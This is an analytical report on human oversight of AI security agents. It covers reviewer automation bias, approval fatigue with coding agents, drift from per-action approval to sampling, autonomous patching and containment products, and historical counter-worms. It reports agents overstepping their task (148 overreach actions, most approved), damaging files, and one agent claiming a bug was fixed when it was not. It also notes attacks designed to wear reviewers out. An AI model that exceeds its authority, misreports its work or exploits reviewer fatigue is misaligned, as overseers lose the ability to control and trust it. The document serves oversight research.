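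That is fair for the verdicts that would have caused work, but the published counts imply that the analysts kept all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. They made 34 other verdicts less serious and two more serious. They may have been right every time, because they knew, for example, that students often set up the kind of network tunnel that the agent flagged as suspicious. Nobody independently checked the 38 alerts, so the study cannot show whether any of them came from a real intrusion. The analysts were also experienced, used the tool by choice and knew that their employer had not officially approved it, which would all tend to make them careful.

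How confident a model sounds also affects whether people accept its advice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), some participants gave up correct answers on security tasks because a model confidently gave wrong ones, while others ignored correct advice that sounded unsure.

### Approval prompts from AI agents

Coding agents provide far more data on approval, because they ask for permission many times a day. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code accepted 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove carelessness, because if only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%.

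To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the figure may understate how often real users would refuse. This does not explain as easily why refusals fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

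| Reviewers | Planted error | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bono: analysts who saw the AI's verdict | Malicious email labelled harmless | 54% |
| Bono: analysts working alone | The same kind of email, no label | 83% |
| Anthropic: testers early in a session | Dangerous command | About 17% |
| Anthropic: testers after 50 or more requests | Dangerous command | About 5% |

The two studies used tasks too different to compare directly, but in each, reviewers caught fewer errors after seeing a reassuring verdict or a long run of requests.

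Letting people choose when an agent must ask for approval does not solve this. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules. Agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Attackers can also exploit this habit of approving requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

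### How approval turns into sampling

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One security manager described how staff come to trust a language model in everyday life, use it at work, and one day skip a review because that is easier. “And then they skip it again and again,” the manager said, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

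To illustrate the drift with the numbers used above, suppose an agent proposes 3,000 actions a day to ten analysts, 1% of the proposals are wrong, and a careful review takes five minutes.

| Stage | What people do | What happens each day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | Accept or reject every proposal | Each proposal gets 96 seconds |
| Approve in batches | Accept 20 similar proposals at once | 150 decisions, and about 1 batch in 5 contains a mistake |
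| Approve by default | Object within 15 minutes, or the agent acts | People review 960 proposals, and 2,040 go ahead unseen |
| Review by sample | Check 2% of actions afterwards | People see about 1 wrong action in 50, after it has taken effect |

People start in the loop. When proposals are approved by default, people move onto the loop, at least for the proposals they have time to open. By the last stage, they are out of the loop for every action, because they review even the sampled actions too late to stop them.

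Each step has a sensible justification. Batches save time, and people often judge related actions better together. A time limit prevents a backlog from delaying an urgent response, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* includes a limited time to veto as one of its ten standard levels of automation. If people rarely object within the limit, the wait seems pointless, and the team replaces it with review of a sample.

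A low objection rate looks the same whether the agent is reliable or the reviewers have stopped reading. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure, so their approvals partly reflected fatigue. A manager who takes those approvals as a sign of trust will loosen the rules for the wrong reason.

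Users often turn off approval checks themselves, with no manager involved. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

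The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when nobody responds. Under approval by default, the action goes ahead. The timer that OpenAI is developing after the July intrusion instead stops an evaluation. A security team can combine the two approaches by letting an agent isolate a laptop immediately but having the isolation expire unless a person confirms it. But if nobody does, a real intruder gets the connection back.

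A large number of alerts about slow, mostly harmless activity can lead defenders to let agents act without approval. In the third premise of the argument, defenders will do this because rogue agents outpace review. Rogue agents would also add to the number of alerts, which would speed up a change that is already under way.

### Whether AI triage restores oversight

AI can reduce the load. Suppose an agent sorts the 3,000 alerts and passes on 150, including 27 of the 30 real ones. Each of the ten analysts then has 15 alerts a day and 32 minutes for each, and 18% of those alerts are real instead of 1%. This would greatly improve the decisions that people still make.

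Bono's results support the reply. Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent sorted the queue and they read only the emails it called malicious. Most of the gain came from not having to read the rest. Analysts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails when they could see the agent's verdict. People also seem to scrutinise decisions more closely when they are larger and less frequent, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste more than concern about safety.

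The weakness is that three of the 2,850 alerts nobody reads are real, and the analysts have no way of noticing. AI triage can fail like this even when it recognises an attack. At Hugging Face, the system apparently identified the intrusion but paged nobody. Analysts may still catch a mistake about an alert that reaches them, but an attacker who learns what the agent filters out can avoid human review altogether.

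Bono nevertheless recommends that analysts stop reviewing "harmless" verdicts, because they usually agree with the agent, and Microsoft's product already closes those emails itself. For each malicious email caught, review at the experiment's proportions would also take more than an hour and produce about five false alarms. But the analysts did catch 54% of the mistakes planted among the agent's "harmless" verdicts, and they would catch none without review.

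Anthropic made a similar choice when it replaced most of Claude Code's requests for approval with an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the planted commands, and people caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. On that evidence, the change made users safer. In an earlier test, though, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

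Both companies used the poor quality of human review to argue for less of it. That argument is sound if the review cannot be improved. But both companies sell the agents concerned, and they compared the automation with tired or hurried reviewers rather than with people who had 32 minutes per decision.

It is also uncertain whether analysts would get those 32 minutes. An employer could keep ten analysts and have them investigate thoroughly, or keep two and have them rush. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed described intense competitive pressure to adopt language models, which makes the smaller team tempting. Most also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, which would fill the queue with alerts again.

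Over time, people may lose the ability to do the check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing automation weakens the skills and attention that oversight needs. There is still little evidence from security work. In Banstola and colleagues' study, one analyst said within four months of the agent's introduction that they no longer worked alerts without it. But participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* who started with a model's help did better afterwards on their own. If skills fade, the fourth premise becomes more plausible, because a team that can no longer do the work cannot easily take it back from an agent.

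### How to tell real review from nominal review

A team can measure whether its reviewers properly check proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Mitchell and colleagues add two warning signs: review times that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise.

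These records are suggestive at best, because a good agent also produces quick approvals and few rejections. Planted errors are a better test, since the team knows the right answer. Giving some analysts the same alert without the AI's verdict would also show how much of the failure comes from the AI, as Bono's comparison of 46% with 17% did. One planted error per analyst per week, at 96 seconds each, would take ten analysts 16 minutes a week between them and yield 130 results in three months. The team has to block the planted actions from taking effect, and some errors should be "harmless" verdicts on real attacks, which reviewers are most likely to miss.

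Mitchell and colleagues warn that measurement is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If managers reward longer reviews, analysts can leave a window open while they do something else. Testing whether analysts catch planted errors is harder to game, unless they learn to recognise those errors.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats an agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate if human approval of its actions is a formality. A team whose analysts miss most planted errors should therefore decide what the agent may do as if nobody were reviewing it. The team could still let the agent isolate a laptop, but should not rely on an analyst's approval to prevent a wrongful shutdown of the payment system.

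## Security products and patching systems that act without approval

Microsoft sells security software that can cut an employee's laptop off from the network without anyone's approval. Google and OpenAI offer agents that find flaws in software and write patches for them, but a developer still has to accept each patch. Much of the difference comes from how much harm a mistake can do. An operator can reconnect a wrongly disconnected laptop with a few clicks, but a bad patch can break a service for everyone who uses it, or leave the flaw open when the owners think they have fixed it.

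Time pressure also explains part of the difference. Containment has to happen while an intruder is inside the network, whereas defenders can often patch a flaw before anyone exploits it.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven computer systems installed their own patches without human help or approval in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Each system ran its own copies of the same set of unfamiliar programs. Over 96 rounds, it had to find flaws in the programs, patch its own copies and attack its rivals' copies.

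In each round, a system's score for a program was the product of three numbers. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the program still worked properly and at normal speed. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. The third number ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the system broke into.

A patch could therefore double the security score, but it also reduced availability. Installing it took the program offline for a round, which scored nothing, and the added checks could slow the program down or break one of its functions. Suppose that *n* rounds remain, that rivals would break into the unpatched program in a share *q* of them, and that a patch would stop every attack but leave availability at *a*. Leaving aside the third number, which the patch does not affect, a system should install the patch when

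2*a*(*n* − 1) > (2 − *q*)*n*.

With ten rounds left, a patch that causes no slowdown is worth installing if rivals would otherwise succeed in more than 20% of the rounds. That threshold rises to 38% if the patch cuts availability to 0.9, and to 92% if it cuts availability to 0.6. A system that could write only slow patches should therefore often have left a known hole open. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier rule for acting without approval, except that the harm from acting is downtime and slowness.

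Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the contest even though it malfunctioned for part of it. Its builders could only watch. This lack of human control was tolerable because nobody depended on the programs, which DARPA had commissioned for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system that no business uses.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. Teams built systems around language models. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes these systems as fully autonomous. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in C and Java projects. The seven finalists together found 54 of them and patched 43 (68%, up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems took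 an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them.

DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the $152 average covers more than repairs, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also counts demonstrating that a flaw exists, or assessing a bug report, as a successful task. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. Less than a quarter of the total went on language models. The $8,300 figure overstates what one system would cost, since seven teams were searching the same code, but it is a better guide to the cost of a repair than $152.

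The systems had less authority than those of 2016, since they submitted their patches for scoring and did not have to keep a live service running under attack. When the teams later worked on software in real use, people were involved again. DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes and tracked how they worked with each project's maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities this way, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

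### Who approves a patch at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. The agent tests its own patches and submits for human review only those that seem to fix the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else. Its developers say it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months (quoted in TechRadar, *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*). Google began offering it to customers as a managed service in July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). To check that a flaw is real, the agent builds an attack and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer controls.

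CodeMender cannot add a patch to a customer's code until the developer has reviewed and approved the changes, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. In November 2026, with the product still in preview, Google reduced the agent's freedom by adding human checks before it writes local files or runs commands, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*.

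Google delegates slightly more through OSS-Fuzz, its free service that looks for bugs in open-source projects by feeding them unusual inputs. Since 29 July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has automatically attached CodeMender's patches to some of its vulnerability reports on C and C++ projects. Projects receive them unless they opt out or have a rule against AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that Google engineers review every patch before a project sees it, but only "as a temporary measure". When Google stops, the maintainer will be the only person checking, and may have little time to do so, since Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that maintainers are already overwhelmed by AI submissions.

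OpenAI's counterpart is Codex Security, an agent formerly called Aardvark. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, it can reproduce a flaw, write a patch and add a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards, but an engineer decides whether to apply the patch. When it scans for flaws on a user's own computer, it runs with that user's permissions and does not pause for approval, so OpenAI tells users to remove unrelated passwords and keys first.

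On 12 November 2026 OpenAI presented another product, Daybreak Defense Factory, which is meant to speed up patch preparation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). It grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people worked with agents to find and fix flaws in OpenAI's own systems. The agents wrote all of the patches. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how people at first checked the agents' work on a few issues at a time, and how the company dropped manual steps as it gained confidence in the results. People now review "consequential changes", a category that OpenAI does not define.

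This resembles the drift from approval to sampling in security operations centres, except that OpenAI planned it and set some limits. It made separate decisions about how much work the agents could do and what they could change. It also stopped the agents from assigning issues to teams until they got better at recognising duplicates, and did not let them reopen issues automatically.

OpenAI reports that it had to roll back 0.53% of the fixes, or about 1 in 190. This suggests that the patches rarely broke anything, but it doesn't show how often they failed to fix the flaw, because nobody has a reason to roll back a patch that causes no disruption. Gatti, who tested coding agents on repairing vulnerabilities, repeatedly saw patches that left the flaw in place. In one case the agent edited the right file, passed every test and reported that it had fixed the bug, but the same weakness remained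 in another branch of the code.

### Whether human review is the bottleneck

Agents now find flaws much faster than projects fix them. Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which 97 had been patched by 22 May 2026, according to Gatti. OpenAI gives figures for each stage of its own work with 41 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
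| --- | --- | --- |
| Issues identified | 858 | |
| Patches produced | 263 | 31% |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 54% |

Maintainers had not accepted 120 of the patches, some of which may still have been awaiting a decision. But 595 issues had no patch, so most of the shortfall arose before maintainers had anything to approve. People were also involved at that stage. Early in this work, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits checked every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the models produce many false positives, which would add to the maintainers' backlog if nobody filtered them out.

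Human review is therefore a bottleneck, but partly because reviewers are correcting the agents' mistakes. The number of mistakes depends heavily on the task. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 26% of the models' patches removed the flaw without creating a new security problem or wrongly changing the application. The company, which sells a password manager, had chosen difficult flaws and given the models some incorrect information about them. Bug reports are often partly wrong, so this is a fair test of what happens when nobody checks them.

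Companies can also give agents part of the review. Anthropic writes that people still help review and approve its code, but that agents now drive this work too. This saves time but may weaken the review. The security analysts in Microsoft's experiment missed far more malicious emails after an agent had labelled them harmless, and a developer could similarly miss a flaw in a patch that another agent has reviewed favourably.

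Faster attacks are a weaker reason to skip patch review than they seem. In November 2026 Google reported that an AI framework had turned security patches into working attacks without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). This is possible because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but review normally comes before publication. Suppose an agent writes a patch in 45 minutes, a maintainer takes five days to review it, and users take another 14 days to install it. If nobody else knows about the flaw, users are exposed for 14 days after publication, with or without the review.

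Reviewing a patch is riskier if an attacker finds the flaw independently. If that happens on the first day, users are exposed for about 19 days, or 14 if the review is skipped. Such cases should become more common as attackers get better models. Even in these cases, installing the reviewed patch within a day would cut the exposure to six days, a much larger reduction than skipping the review. Many organisations already install updates automatically for this reason, but a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

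### Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption in 2022, according to Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR’s automatic attack disruption*. It is part of Defender, the company's main security product for businesses. It originally targeted what Microsoft calls human-operated attacks, such as ransomware, in which criminals work their way through a network, encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment.

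Microsoft says its system combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications into one incident, rather than acting on a single suspicious sign. It then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls and is using to spread, and contains them while the attack is still under way. Microsoft leaves investigation, remediation and bringing assets back online to the customer's security staff.

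The strongest action is to isolate a device, which blocks its outside network connections except those to Microsoft's security services and any others the customer has exempted. Microsoft says the required confidence threshold is "maintained at 99% precision", meaning that at least 99 of every 100 devices it isolates should really be compromised. This is the vendor's own figure, and it is hard to achieve. In a million events, the detector in the earlier example caught 99 malicious ones but raised 9,999 false alarms. To reach 99% precision while still catching those 99, it could raise only one false alarm. Combining signals makes this easier, since a strange login followed by mass encryption of files is far more likely to be an attack than a strange login alone.

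Microsoft's threshold is also much higher than the 1% certainty that justified disconnecting a laptop in the earlier calculation. Caution makes sense for a company that does not know what each customer's machines are worth and could repeat one error across thousands of customers. But it means the system leaves a laptop connected when it estimates only a 90% chance of an attack, even though most owners would probably want it to act. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses, so a product could reach 99% by acting only on the most obvious ones.

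According to Microsoft, an operator can reverse a containment action by selecting it in the history of Defender's Action center and choosing "Undo". This puts people on the loop, provided that somebody is watching. People with the role of Security Administrator or higher can also exclude particular users or machines in advance, but Microsoft recommends against it because exclusions weaken the protection. That advice is sound for most laptops but less convincing for a machine that a payment system depends on, where a wrongful isolation could do far more harm than Microsoft's general threshold can account for.

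According to Appel, who writes about configuring Microsoft's security tools, attack disruption is on by default once a customer has set up the necessary products. Software can therefore gain the authority to disconnect a customer's staff without anyone there having decided to allow it. The third premise of the argument about rogue agents is that defenders choose to let their agents act because they are under pressure, but here the vendor makes that choice and the customer has to find a setting to reverse it.

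This kind of isolation would probably not have helped during the 26-minute gap at Hugging Face, when containing one machine quickly could have made the most difference. This is because Microsoft supports it on workstations, while the machine that leaked its secrets at Hugging Face was part of a platform that processes datasets. Google is moving into this area and says its automated threat hunts for cloud systems can isolate threats in real time, Pogorelec reports.

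### Levels of autonomy

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* describes ten levels that can be used to compare these systems. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs people. At levels 8 and 9 it tells people progressively less about what it has done, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores them. The placements below are based on each developer's description of its system.

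| System | What it does without approval | Level | Default and exclusions | How people reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Grand Challenge systems | Attack rivals, write and install patches | 10 | No human control during the contest | They cannot |
| Microsoft's attack disruption | Isolates devices, contains user accounts | 7 | On by default; administrators can exclude assets | Undo in the Action center |
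| CodeMender | Finds flaws and drafts patches | 5 for patches | User starts a scan and can limit it to one folder | Reject the draft |
| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | Drafts patches for bug reports | 4 | On for eligible projects, which can opt out | Decline the patch |
| Codex Security | Scans code and drafts patches | 7 for local scans, 5 for patches | User chooses what to scan | Reject the draft |
| OpenAI's internal operation | Sorts and assigns issues, writes patches | 5 for consequential changes, perhaps 7 for routine ones | Automatic reopening of issues is off | Roll back the fix |

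The same product can operate at two levels of autonomy, because looking for a flaw and changing the code are separate decisions. The model accounts for this by giving separate ratings to four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. By late 2026 the patching agents had a great deal of autonomy in finding and analysing flaws, but much less in acting on the results.

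A higher level is not always more dangerous, however. Isolating one laptop at level 7 is safer than changing a payment system at level 5 if the person approving the change has stopped reading the requests. Similarly, if reviewers approved CodeMender's patches without checking them, it would in practice move from level 5 to something like level 7, even though its settings and documentation would stay the same.

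### Official guidance

Governments have not told defenders to involve a person in every decision. In May 2025, Australian and US cybersecurity agencies and their partners published advice on platforms that automate a security team's responses. The agencies warned that such a platform can mistake normal activity for an attack and disrupt the organisation's own services, and that it does not replace human incident responders. In December 2025, many of the same agencies issued principles for using AI in industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations. Under these principles, operators should keep people responsible for safety decisions and make sure critical operations can continue if the AI fails.

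Binding rules on human oversight may not apply to defensive agents. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. But according to a recital to the act, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A defensive agent that can disconnect part of a water company's network might therefore be exempt from the requirement, even though a wrong decision could interrupt the water supply.

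Vendors' advice is similar to that of governments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI recommends that organisations begin with read-only scans and alert reviews, then add live triage and limited automatic actions, and keep human oversight for high-impact decisions. But "high-impact" is open to interpretation, and a security team with a backlog has a reason to define it narrowly, for example by treating the isolation of each laptop as a separate decision. A limit on how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour without approval would be harder to reinterpret.

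### Why defenders delegated

Attack speed explains automatic containment well. Ransomware can spread through a network overnight, and someone who has to wake up and read an alert will often be too late. But Microsoft was automating its response to human criminals in 2022, well before agents could carry out an intrusion on their own. Defenders had already moved some way towards the situation predicted in the third premise without facing any rogue agents.

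For patching, the shortage and cost of skilled people seem to have mattered more. When DARPA presented the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, its director described current methods as slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce, and added that attackers were using AI. The open-source maintainers who work with Google and OpenAI have a more immediate problem with the number of reports they receive, many of which come from AI tools that defenders run. Automated discovery thus creates more work than people can keep up with, which would be a reason to automate repairs even if attackers didn't improve.

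Marketing overstates how much security work people have delegated to AI. Google Cloud advertises that CodeMender can "eliminate manual verification and patching", but states on the same page that a developer must review every change. OpenAI promises to take customers from findings to fixes "at the push of a button". OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes how agents at the financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days and people reviewed the changes, but the link to Ramp's own account reads "100 vulnerabilities patched with 0 humans".

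The same playbook uses the July intrusion at Hugging Face to argue that defence by people alone cannot keep pace. Brockman, OpenAI's president, urges defenders in *The Defender's Window* to adopt AI at "turbo speed". Rogue agents have become part of the case for automated defence, but the people making that case sell the products, and in July people at OpenAI had two weeks to act on an alert. The incident may well have increased demand, but it does not explain the design of products that were already in use or under development.

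So far, these products offer little support for the fourth premise, that authority is hard to take back. Customers can undo an isolation, exclude a machine or opt out of automatic patches, and Google made CodeMender ask for permission more often. Staffing is more likely to be the obstacle. OpenAI's emergency effort took priority over everything except critical business operations, and the company has since moved its staff towards setting limits and handling exceptions while agents do the routine work. It could withdraw the agents' access immediately, but would then have to find engineers to write the patches.

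## Worms released to remove other worms

Security software normally runs only where somebody has installed it, but a defender that copied itself could also reach machines whose owners had installed nothing. The idea is about as old as computer networks. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, an engineer at the US company BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper, which moved across the same network deleting Creeper. Both were experiments on a small research network, so they provide little evidence of what such a program would do on strangers' computers.

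Programmers later released counter-worms, which remove or block other worms, onto other people's computers. Counter-worms are the closest historical test of a defender that spreads by itself, although none used AI.

### Welchia

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows and published a patch. Twenty-six days later a worm called Blaster began to spread through the flaw, because many people had not installed the patch. A week later, an unknown author released Welchia, also called Nachi, which entered computers through the same flaw. Welchia removed any copy of Blaster it found and tried to download Microsoft's patch, according to *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003). It could also enter some machines through an older flaw, so patching the first flaw did not always keep it out. The author had programmed it to delete itself from 1 January 2004.

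Welchia found new machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, to one address after another. Thousands of infected machines doing this continuously can overload a network. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* quotes the security company Symantec, which reported severe disruption inside large companies and said the worm was stopping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

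The best-known victim was the US Navy. Welchia shut down its unclassified computer system on 18 August, although Blaster had not infected the Navy, according to Smarter MSP, a trade blog. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, relayed a report that three quarters of the network the Navy shared with the Marine Corps was unusable, and called this the “final nail in the coffin” for defensive worms. The Marine Corps escaped because it had not finished moving to the shared network, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Welchia also interrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. Rowe (2003) wrote that the worm's pings had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University in Michigan, which was also dealing with a power cut.

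In terms of the earlier rule for acting without approval, the Navy suffered the full harm of a defensive action against an infection it did not have. At most it gained a patch, which it could have installed itself at a quiet time.

The expiry date did little to limit this damage because it was four and a half months after the release. The Navy lost its network on the first day, and the university lost its network by the second. To prevent this, the worm would have had to expire within hours, and it would then have patched very little. The worm's author had no known way to stop it before it expired.

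Welchia must have removed Blaster from many machines, but there is no good estimate of whether it did more good than harm. Johanns notes that it worked only on the English, Korean and Chinese versions of Windows. Nineteen research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants. Some security companies counted Welchia as one of those variants, so the figure may include the cost of recovering from Welchia as well as Blaster.

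### Hajime and BrickerBot

In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, routers and similar devices by logging in with their factory passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Another worm, Hajime, appeared at about the same time, broke into many of the same devices and closed several of the entry points that Mirai and other worms used. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues followed Hajime for more than a year and reported in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* that it had only spread itself and had not attacked anyone. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices*, it displayed a message every ten minutes in which its author claimed to be “just a white hat”, a well-intentioned hacker.

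The protection was short-lived. The median infection lasted about five hours, which the researchers took as a sign that devices often restart and become infected again. After each restart, whichever worm finds the device first gets it. Suppose both worms search at random, and that Hajime's probes reach a given device at an average rate *h* and Mirai's at a rate *m*. The chance that Hajime arrives first is

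*h* / (*h* + *m*).

Hajime has to probe nine times as often as Mirai to reach a vulnerable machine first nine times out of ten. A counter-worm that protects machines by reaching them first therefore has to send more traffic than the worm it is meant to stop, and Welchia's traffic had already disrupted networks.

Unlike Welchia, Hajime remained under its author's control. Each copy checked for updates daily, and the author signed them cryptographically so that nobody else could issue one. Herwig and colleagues collected 50 updates between mid-March and the end of May 2018. One of them added a new way into routers, and the number of active copies doubled almost immediately, reaching about 95,000.

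The device owners had no such control. Restarting a camera removed Hajime, but the worm would probably be back within hours. Symantec noted that Hajime installed its own backdoor, which its author could later use to turn the devices into a huge attack network. A system is correctable if its rightful operators can stop or change it. Only Hajime's anonymous author, who owned none of the devices, could update the worm, and perhaps shut it down, across the world in a day.

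BrickerBot's author, known as The Janit0r, chose a cruder method and destroyed vulnerable devices before Mirai could use them. Radware's *BrickerBot* (2017) reports that the security company's decoy devices recorded 1,895 such attempts in four days that year. BrickerBot was not strictly a worm, because it did not use the devices it hit to spread, as SiliconANGLE's *Nasty new bot bricks devices in ‘permanent denial-of-service’ attack* (2017) explained. Its author could therefore end the campaign by shutting it down, and announced their retirement that December. But stopping did not repair the destroyed devices, and F5, another security company, noted that their owners might well buy replacements that were just as insecure.

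The Janit0r claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices. That figure should be compared with the number of devices a worm could enter, rather than with the 8.4 billion connected devices forecast for 2017, the comparison F5 used when it called the total barely a blip. Hajime, which infected a similar range of devices, had about 95,000 active copies at once. If even a tenth of The Janit0r's claim is true, BrickerBot destroyed about ten times that number over its lifetime. F5 did see a lull in attacks on connected devices in 2017 and suspected that BrickerBot or Hajime had caused it, but lacked the data to confirm this. BrickerBot, the most destructive of these programs, may therefore be the most likely to have reduced the threat, but it also destroyed devices belonging to people who had done nothing wrong except buy a badly made product, such as a camera.

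Anonymous authors released all three programs without the owners' consent. The organisations that ran the affected networks had good reasons not to release such programs, since they would have been liable for the damage. Fast worms put defenders under great pressure, but only vigilantes with nothing to lose responded with self-spreading programs. This counts somewhat against the third premise of the argument about rogue agents.

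### Bontchev's conditions for a good virus

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, had described most of these problems in 1994, nine years before Welchia. He asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Viruses that people had written to remove other viruses failed on at least ten of them, according to Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*

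Bontchev left open the possibility of a good virus. The closest attempt he knew of was a design by computer scientist Fred Cohen for a program that spread through a network and deleted temporary files. It entered only machines on which the administrator had placed an invitation file, and it shut down copies that did too little work. Bontchev still rejected it because an attacker could easily alter it and each machine could delete its own temporary files.

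His own, stricter proposal was that a beneficial virus should enter a machine only if the administrator has sent it a signed invitation, and that the machine and the virus should verify each other's identity. The table lists his main conditions alongside what a more capable program, such as an AI agent, could do about each objection.

| Objection | Bontchev's condition | Would more capability help? |
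| --- | --- | --- |
| Control: nobody can predict where it will spread | It spreads only by invitation | No, and less predictable behaviour could make this worse |
| Consent: it changes other people's machines | The owner invites it first | No |
| Compatibility: it may break other software | It leaves other programs alone, and the administrator checks it beforehand | Yes, an agent could inspect a machine and test a change first |
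| Resource use: copies consume computing power and traffic | Its costs are negligible beside its benefits | Partly, since it could search more selectively, but running a language model is expensive |
| Bugs: the author cannot fix copies already released | Signed updates and stop orders reach every copy | Partly, since an agent might notice the damage it was doing |
| Misuse: an attacker can adapt it | Cryptographic checks expose altered copies | No, a more capable program is more useful to a thief |
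| Effectiveness: an ordinary program could do the same job | It does only work that copying does better | Only on machines that nobody manages |

An agent would improve on Welchia most in compatibility. It could check what a computer was used for, wait until night to restart it, and slow down if the network became congested. These precautions might have prevented the Navy's outage.

Bugs are a harder problem. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox tested a worm that spread to idle office computers and used them for shared calculations. The researchers meant well and were working on their employer's computers, but copies sometimes became corrupted, and worms left running overnight got out of control and crashed machines across the network. The researchers gave up the experiments. An agent could check its copies for corruption, but this might not catch a mistake in its judgement, because every copy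 would run the same model and might make the same mistake.

An agent's flexibility also makes it harder to remove. Welchia behaved much the same way on every machine, so administrators could write one set of instructions for deleting it. If a defensive agent entered each network differently and made different changes in each, administrators would have to investigate every case separately.

A virus that asks for permission before entering a program can do harm by causing a delay. Bontchev imagines this happening on a hospital computer during a task on which a patient's life depends. He therefore wanted administrators to send the invitation in advance, so that they would decide once and nobody would have to answer a prompt in an emergency.

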